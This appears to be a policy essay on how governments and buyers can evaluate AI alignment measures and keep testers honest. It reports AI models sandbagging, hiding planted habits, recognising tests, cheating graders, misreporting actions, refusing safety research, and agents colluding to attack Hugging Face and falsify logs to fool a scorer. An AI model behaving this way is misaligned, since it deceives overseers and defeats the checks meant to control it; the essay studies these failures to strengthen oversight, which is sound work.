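A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that they could do better. The other three did not sandbag. The red team could also give models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

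The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the methods are worse than guessing. But the results don't justify paying for these methods as a reliable detector.

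In an earlier practice round, the red team barely tried to hide the sandbagging, and reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked. When a supplier demonstrates its measures on faults it planted itself, the test may be more like the practice round than the real one. Buyers could ask who planted the faults and how hard they tried to hide them.

The study's most useful result was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This didn't reliably identify sandbaggers, because honest models sometimes improved too. But a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to prove that it was holding back. It can train the model on a few correct answers and measure the result. The answers have to come from the same test, because training on other tests didn't work. Sandbagging that a model developed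 on its own might also be harder to undo than a password lock.

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They planted one of 14 habits in each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods of planting each habit and two methods of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the habit, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

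The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The most helpful extra tool had another AI model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58%, mostly through gains on the models that were easier to audit. On the models that were hardest to audit, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful.

Tools that look inside a model helped less than the best prompting tools. One used sparse autoencoders, publicly released by Goodfire, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. This tool brought little overall benefit, though it helped in some cases. On one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 attempts with the tool, up from one in 16 without it, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another internal tool,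 meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it had no obvious reason to make Goodfire's autoencoders look bad. But the autoencoders date from January 2025, and an AI agent used them without help from Goodfire's staff. The result is a reason not to expect much from the software alone, but it doesn't show what the company's specialists could achieve for a paying customer.

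Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that revealed useful clues in separate tests did not help the agent during an investigation. The agent ignored some of these tools, and at other times it had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. A buyer should therefore ask to see a tool tested by the people or agents who will use it. All 56 models had a planted habit, so the success rates are a form of sensitivity and do not give a false-alarm rate, which the buyer would also need.

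### Training models not to act covertly

Developers can also try to prevent concealment through training. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught OpenAI models written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. On tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

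The measured rate of covert action fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often recognised the tests, which made them less likely to act covertly. As an extreme case, suppose a model acts covertly in 13% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognised no tests before training, and training only taught it to recognise 97% of them, the measured rate would still fall from 13% to 0.4%, but the model would be just as deceptive as before when it thought nobody was testing it. The true effect of the training is probably somewhere between no improvement and a thirtyfold one, but the two measured rates aren't enough to determine where.

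Several later papers give reasons for caution. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes training against scheming as only a partial remedy. It also cites an experiment in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues note that training against covert action carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They also cite METR's finding that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. The model hid code in its work to extract information about the tests that would mark it.

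How often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable sign of whether it behaves differently under oversight. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied a model built to do so. That model mentioned being in a test in 0–1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a control. A buyer who trusted the model that mentioned tests least would have chosen the one built to change its behavior.

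AISI has tried to make its tests more like real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Three models were Anthropic's and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers imitated the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and collected records of AISI staff using the real product.

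The researchers then showed Anthropic's models pairs of transcripts of routine tasks, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests to the models than real work did. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

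AISI found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. The two newer Claude models often refused to help, for example with research intended to reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, but it could be a nuisance for a laboratory that relies on AI for its safety research.

These results are mild evidence that the four models would not sabotage such work, and they come from a public body with no product to sell. AISI warns that a model might wait to sabotage the work until it was highly confident it would not be caught. The test is also weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested, ran the simulations for all of them, and because AISI could not read GPT-5's full reasoning.

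Højmark and colleagues avoided the need for a perfectly realistic test by changing what the model believed about its grader. They put these beliefs into training documents, because models sometimes treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. Their measure is the gap between two copies of a model with opposite beliefs:

gap = rate when the grader rewards the behaviour − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

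In each copy, the documents describe another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as wanting the opposite of what the grader wants. A large gap means the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. For breaking a promise, the gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version of o3 to 78 in the late one.

The researchers also measured harmless programming habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, across 14 sets of programming tasks. The late version of o3 was more inclined to side with the grader on these habits too. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the gap changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the late version was simply more suggestible.

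To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader. They then tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, cheating had increased the average gap from 33 to 86 points, but in the other only from 2 to 15.

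The study gives a buyer good reason to ask how a model behaves when its grader would reward the wrong thing, but it is less useful for certifying a model. The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. With a new model, a small gap could mean either that the model doesn't seek its grader's approval or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. OpenAI carried out most of the training, and a buyer would likewise need a developer's help to repeat the experiment on a model it cannot retrain.

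### Tools on sale

There is some independent evidence about commercial filters. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) compared tools meant to detect malicious prompts. Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and Vigil did best overall, catching a fairly high share of malicious prompts while rarely flagging harmless ones. But their results varied with the attack: in one set of attack prompts, none got past Lakera Guard, while about 24% got past Vigil. LLM Guard was also about ten times slower than Lakera Guard, which matters if a customer is waiting for an answer.

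These results help in choosing between filters, but they do not show how well a filter would stop someone who keeps changing the prompt until it gets through. Defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests have often failed when independent researchers tested them. The products may also have changed since 2025. The study found sellers notably secretive about how their tools work, and concluded that testing every tool would take a bigger budget or a partner such as MITRE, an American non-profit that evaluates security products. A public funder could pay for such comparisons every year.

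*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to reduce the number of false claims a language model makes. A probe uses the model's internal activity to identify claims that the model may have invented. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correcting itself when it is uncertain about a claim.

This is a sensible use of interpretability, and an outsider could check it by counting false claims before and after the training. The buyer should not use the probe to count them, because the model may have learned to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. The same technique would be much harder to check if a company used it to reduce deception.

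### The model OpenAI held back

Alignment tests can also change what a company sells. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had gone beyond users' instructions and misreported its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

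The problem was closely related to what would have made the model valuable. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when an agent's first attempt fails, but it becomes a problem when every remaining way to finish the task breaks a rule.

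OpenAI became stricter about alignment after the GPT-4o update in 2025. By September 2026, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could stop a model from being used even inside the company.

The decision delayed a product that customers would have paid for, so it is good evidence that OpenAI took the findings seriously. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

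Jain's reported statement doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra's rate of misbehaviour or the rate OpenAI would have accepted, and outsiders can't tell from it how much worse the model was than those already on sale. Such cases are still useful to a public buyer, who has little reason to think a supplier's tests could stop a release if they never have.

### Which measures have passed

The table sorts the measures by the evidence for them. The last group contains measures whose main published results come from the people who designed or sell them. Some of these may well work. The methods tested in Apollo Research's joint studies with OpenAI are in this group because the same researchers designed them and measured the results.

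Undoing sandbagging reveals what a model can do, and filters protect against misuse, but neither makes a model aligned. The training against covert action is the most direct attempt at alignment, and its results are the hardest to interpret.

| Result so far | Measure | Main finding or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Works within limits | Training on correct answers to undo sandbagging | Restored full performance in the planted sandbaggers, but natural sandbagging may be harder to undo |
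| Works within limits | The best filters for malicious prompts | Did well on fixed sets of prompts, but attackers can adapt |
| Failed | Reading transcripts and varying prompts to detect well-hidden sandbagging | Missed a sandbagger and led to false accusations |
| Failed | Pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty during an audit | Made the AI auditor less successful |
| Failed | One benchmark score as a measure of overall safety | Often tracks ability or disagrees with other safety scores |
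| Little benefit | Goodfire's free autoencoders as an aid to an AI auditor | Helped with a few hidden habits but not overall |
| Not yet tested by outsiders | Training against covert action | Measured rates fell sharply, but models often recognised the tests |
| Not yet tested by outsiders | AI auditors with tools that vary the prompts | Found 58% of planted habits at best, with no known false-alarm rate |
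| Not yet tested by outsiders | Changing a model's beliefs about its grader | Usually identified planted preferences, but a small gap is hard to interpret |
| Not yet tested by outsiders | Goodfire's training against false claims | An outsider could check it by counting errors |
| Not yet tested by outsiders | OpenAI's alignment tests before release | Stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but might miss a model that behaves well only in tests |

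## Who checks the work, and how payment can depend on the result

An outside test is useful to a buyer only if the tester can see enough to find faults and is willing to report them. A tester that depends on the tested company for fees and access may fail both conditions. Suppose a developer pays a tester £200,000 a year to review its models. A harsh report could end that income, and the developer's rivals may not want to hire a harsh tester either. If nobody rechecks the work, a lenient report carries no penalty. The tester can be lenient without lying, by picking easy cases, accepting a doubtful explanation or stopping when the budget runs out.

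### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to measure air and water pollution and send the readings to the regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

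Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an auditing reform on a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 factories. They randomly assigned each factory in this group an auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

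Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting a pollution standard. Many of these false passes were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The reform cut the rate of false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

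Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little reason to improve.

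The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, though, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a well-paid auditor could still invent the readings. Checks alone would be weak if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring auditors work.

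A government could copy much of the Gujarat scheme for AI. It could charge developers for testing, put the money in a common pool, assign testers at random and pay someone else to repeat a fifth of their work. But far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for deception than the 42 audit firms that took part in the scheme's first year. Random assignment would do little if the same three testers rotated among a few developers and needed to stay on good terms with all of them.

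Rechecking an AI test is also harder than rechecking a pollution reading, which a second inspector can do by measuring the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second AI tester may have the same blind spots as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which the buyer secretly changes what the auditor is measuring and checks whether the auditor reports the change. For AI, the government could plant faults in some of the models it gives testers and leave the others unchanged. It could pay testers more for catching the faults and less for flagging sound models, so that they have no reason to flag everything.

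### Funders and governments with an interest in the answer

OpenAI's £5.6 million made up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and AISI also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence how AISI chooses projects and only lets AISI fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

This conflict of interest is much weaker than the one in Gujarat, because OpenAI doesn't pick its own examiner and the money goes to researchers rather than AISI's testing staff. But AISI's rules let funders score applications by their own criteria, so the arrangement relies partly on OpenAI not using that power to favour convenient research. AISI may also be reluctant to embarrass a company that could pay for a future round. AISI could reduce both risks by publishing how each funder scored the applications, or by accepting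 company money only through a pool that gives donors no say.

State laboratories avoid some commercial conflicts but depend on politicians. The American centre that assesses AI models, part of the Commerce Department, was called CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre. Its officials now had to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

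The centre's director lost the job in April within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. In November, the head of its parent institute was running it temporarily. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Two anonymous sources are limited evidence for the new reporting line, and neither is quoted as saying that anyone changed a result. The halt in publication matters more, because without published results outsiders can't tell whether officials have interfered. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Congress could require something similar for AI by fixing a publication date before each test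 begins, so that officials can't base the decision to publish on the result.

A government that buys shares in AI companies has a financial interest as well. If Britain's Sovereign AI Fund invested in a safety company and AISI then tested its product, a bad result would reduce the value of the state's own investment. Managers of such a fund may also have conflicts of interest, particularly if they come from venture capital and still hold stakes in companies that want public money. The fund can publish its managers' interests and keep them out of decisions about those companies. It should also have no say over who tests the products.

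### What the tester can see

Even an independent tester can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer controls the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares.

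METR had been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing and staffing. METR took no fee but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three.

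The estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on which models METR included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are added. The speed of progress matters to anyone funding safety research because, if it has doubled, a two-year alignment project has to cope with as much change in the models as a four-year project would have before.

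The visit showed what a buyer can miss by reading only public documents. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

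In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic expanded METR's access after the critical May review.

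The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

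Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and people worried about an AI race should not want it to publish information that would speed up the race. But outside readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A government could ask for a second reader from a body such as AISI, who would see the full report and be free to publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. This would reveal no technical details and cost much less than repeating the assessment.

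### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that would score their work.

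The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified. An auditor who relies on an AI system's logs therefore needs to know whether the system can alter them.

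OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. The result is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The investigators took no fee, although they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Neither organisation seems to need developers' money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months, and Stan writes that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. They do, however, need developers to give them access. METR explains in a footnote that the team worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction,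 though the team stands by its substantive conclusions.

Paying testers from a common pool would solve only part of the problem. In Gujarat, a factory couldn't turn away its assigned auditor without breaking the rules, but AI developers can mostly decide which testers to admit and what to show them. A public funder could make access a condition of its contracts, including the testers' right to return if the first set of data is incomplete. It has less power over a frontier developer that doesn't need its money, and would probably need a law to secure access there.

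METR has also done the kind of test most useful to a buyer of safety measures. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new weaknesses. Six person-weeks of skilled attack costs little compared with a £1 million contract, and a supplier that refused to allow it would give the buyer some reason to doubt its safety measures.

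### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private companies, called verifiers, to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required level of safety, and each developer would have to hire a verifier to make sure it met that level. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the verifiers, which needs fewer specialists than supervising every AI system, and would withdraw the licence of any that let dangerous systems through.

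The proposal is weak because developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence and could lose it for lying, but many of their readings were false. A verifier that approves a badly misaligned model might not be found out for years, if at all. The proposal would be stronger if the regulator assigned the verifiers and retested some of the systems they had approved.

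In 2025, California considered a version of this idea in Senate Bill 813, which would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems. The bill did not become law that year. The protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have made lenient certification more harmful, because victims of a wrongly certified system would have found it harder to win compensation.

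The law generally requires less than these proposals would. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get outside audits or insurance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for independent evaluators in some cases, but signing it is voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The accord is also voluntary, and ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

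Insurers have more reason than most to want an accurate test, because they lose money if it is wrong. Suppose a company buys £10 million of cover against a failure with a 2% chance of happening each year. The insurer expects to pay out £200,000 a year. If a safety measure halves the chance, the insurer could cut the premium by £100,000 and be no worse off. If the measure doesn't work but a lenient tester says it does, an insurer that made this cut would undercharge by £100,000 a year, so it has a reason to drop that tester. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began selling insurance for AI agents alongside audits in 2025.

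A fault in a widely used model is harder to insure against because it could affect every customer at once. If 1,000 companies each had a £10 million policy, the insurer would collect about £200 million a year in premiums and could owe £10 billion in a day. It would probably limit its cover or exclude such faults, and it would have no financial reason to investigate the faults it excluded, which may be the ones that matter most for alignment.

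### Paying for results

A buyer can also use the payment terms to discourage suppliers whose tools don't work. Suppose a ministry offers £1 million for software that detects AI agents concealing what they are doing. The ministry pays 40% on delivery and the other 60% if the software passes a test the supplier has never seen. Developing the software costs any bidder £600,000. A tool that works has a 90% chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance.

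expected pay = £0.4m + (£0.6m × chance of passing)

The firm with the sound tool expects to be paid £0.94 million and gains £340,000 on average. The firm with the hollow tool expects £0.46 million and loses £140,000. If both firms know whether their tools work, only the first will bid. The ministry then avoids the market for lemons without judging the tools before it signs the contract, because the suppliers use their own knowledge to decide whether to bid.

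An honest firm may bid because it wrongly believes that its tool works. The contract still protects the ministry from most of the cost, since the ministry will keep the £600,000 nine times in ten. But how well the contract works depends on the quality of the test, as the table shows for the same contract and development cost.

| Test | Sound tool passes | Hollow tool passes | Expected pay for sound tool | Expected pay for hollow tool | Who gains by bidding |
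|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and secret | 90% | 10% | £0.94m | £0.46m | Sound firm only |
| Poor at telling them apart | 60% | 50% | £0.76m | £0.70m | Both |
| Leaked | 90% | 90% | £0.94m | £0.94m | Both |
| Too harsh on sound tools | 30% | 10% | £0.58m | £0.46m | Neither |

Free retests can also ruin a good test. A hollow tool with a 10% chance of passing each time has about a 34% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts. Its supplier's expected payment would be £606,000, slightly more than the development cost. The ministry should allow few retests and use new material each time. It should also disclose only whether the tool passed, because detailed scores would help a supplier work out what was in the test.

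A bigger problem is that a hollow tool may be cheap to make. If it costs only £100,000, its supplier expects a profit of £360,000 under the original contract, more than the sound firm expects. Almost all of this comes from the payment on delivery. The ministry could instead pay £50,000 on delivery and £950,000 if the tool passed two independent hidden tests. The hollow tool would have a 1% chance of passing both, so its supplier would expect to be paid less than £60,000 and would lose money. The sound tool would have an 81% chance of passing both, so its supplier would expect to be paid about £820,000.

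These terms are hard on small companies. The sound firm would have a 19% chance of spending £600,000 and getting back only £50,000, which could bankrupt a ten-person start-up. Paying only at the end also removes the early prototype funding that helped young energy firms. Bigger firms could absorb the loss more easily, so the ministry might end up with fewer ineffective tools but also fewer new ideas.

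Paying by milestone is a compromise. The ministry could give five teams £100,000 each to build a prototype, run a hidden test, and give the best two £250,000 each to finish. It would still spend £1 million in total, but no team would get more than £100,000 unless it did well in the test. The Alignment Project already pays in stages, based on reports. That is reasonable for mathematics or theory, where a hidden test may make no sense, but a team building a detector could have to show that the detector works.

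Keeping a test secret is difficult when the product being tested is an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out within hours how to generate the codes that were supposed to prove they had completed their tasks. They did not submit the codes, because they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts for signs of cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A ministry should therefore keep its test material and scoring software on computers that the product cannot reach, and let an organisation with no stake in the result run the test.

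With a prize, the buyer pays only for success and doesn't have to choose a team in advance. Prizes suit problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, DARPA planted flaws in widely used software and asked teams to build systems that could find and fix them. The winners received $4 million, and the systems found real flaws as well as planted ones. This gives some support for planting faults in hidden tests of AI safety measures, although a coding mistake doesn't try to avoid detection as a deceptive model might.

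An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A government could promise to buy 100 licences, at £50,000 each, for the first deception detector that passes its tests. A company with a 20% chance of succeeding would have expected sales of £1 million, enough to justify spending £600,000, and private investors could bear the risk of failure.

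Investors would have to believe that the government would still want the product when it was ready. After AISI dropped its promised second round of grants, a press release would probably not convince them. The commitment would need to be a binding contract with the money set aside and a standard that stays meaningful as AI changes. Vaccine makers could aim at a known disease, and health authorities already knew how to test their products. A detector that takes three years to develop might pass a test written for today's models but be useless on the models in use by then.
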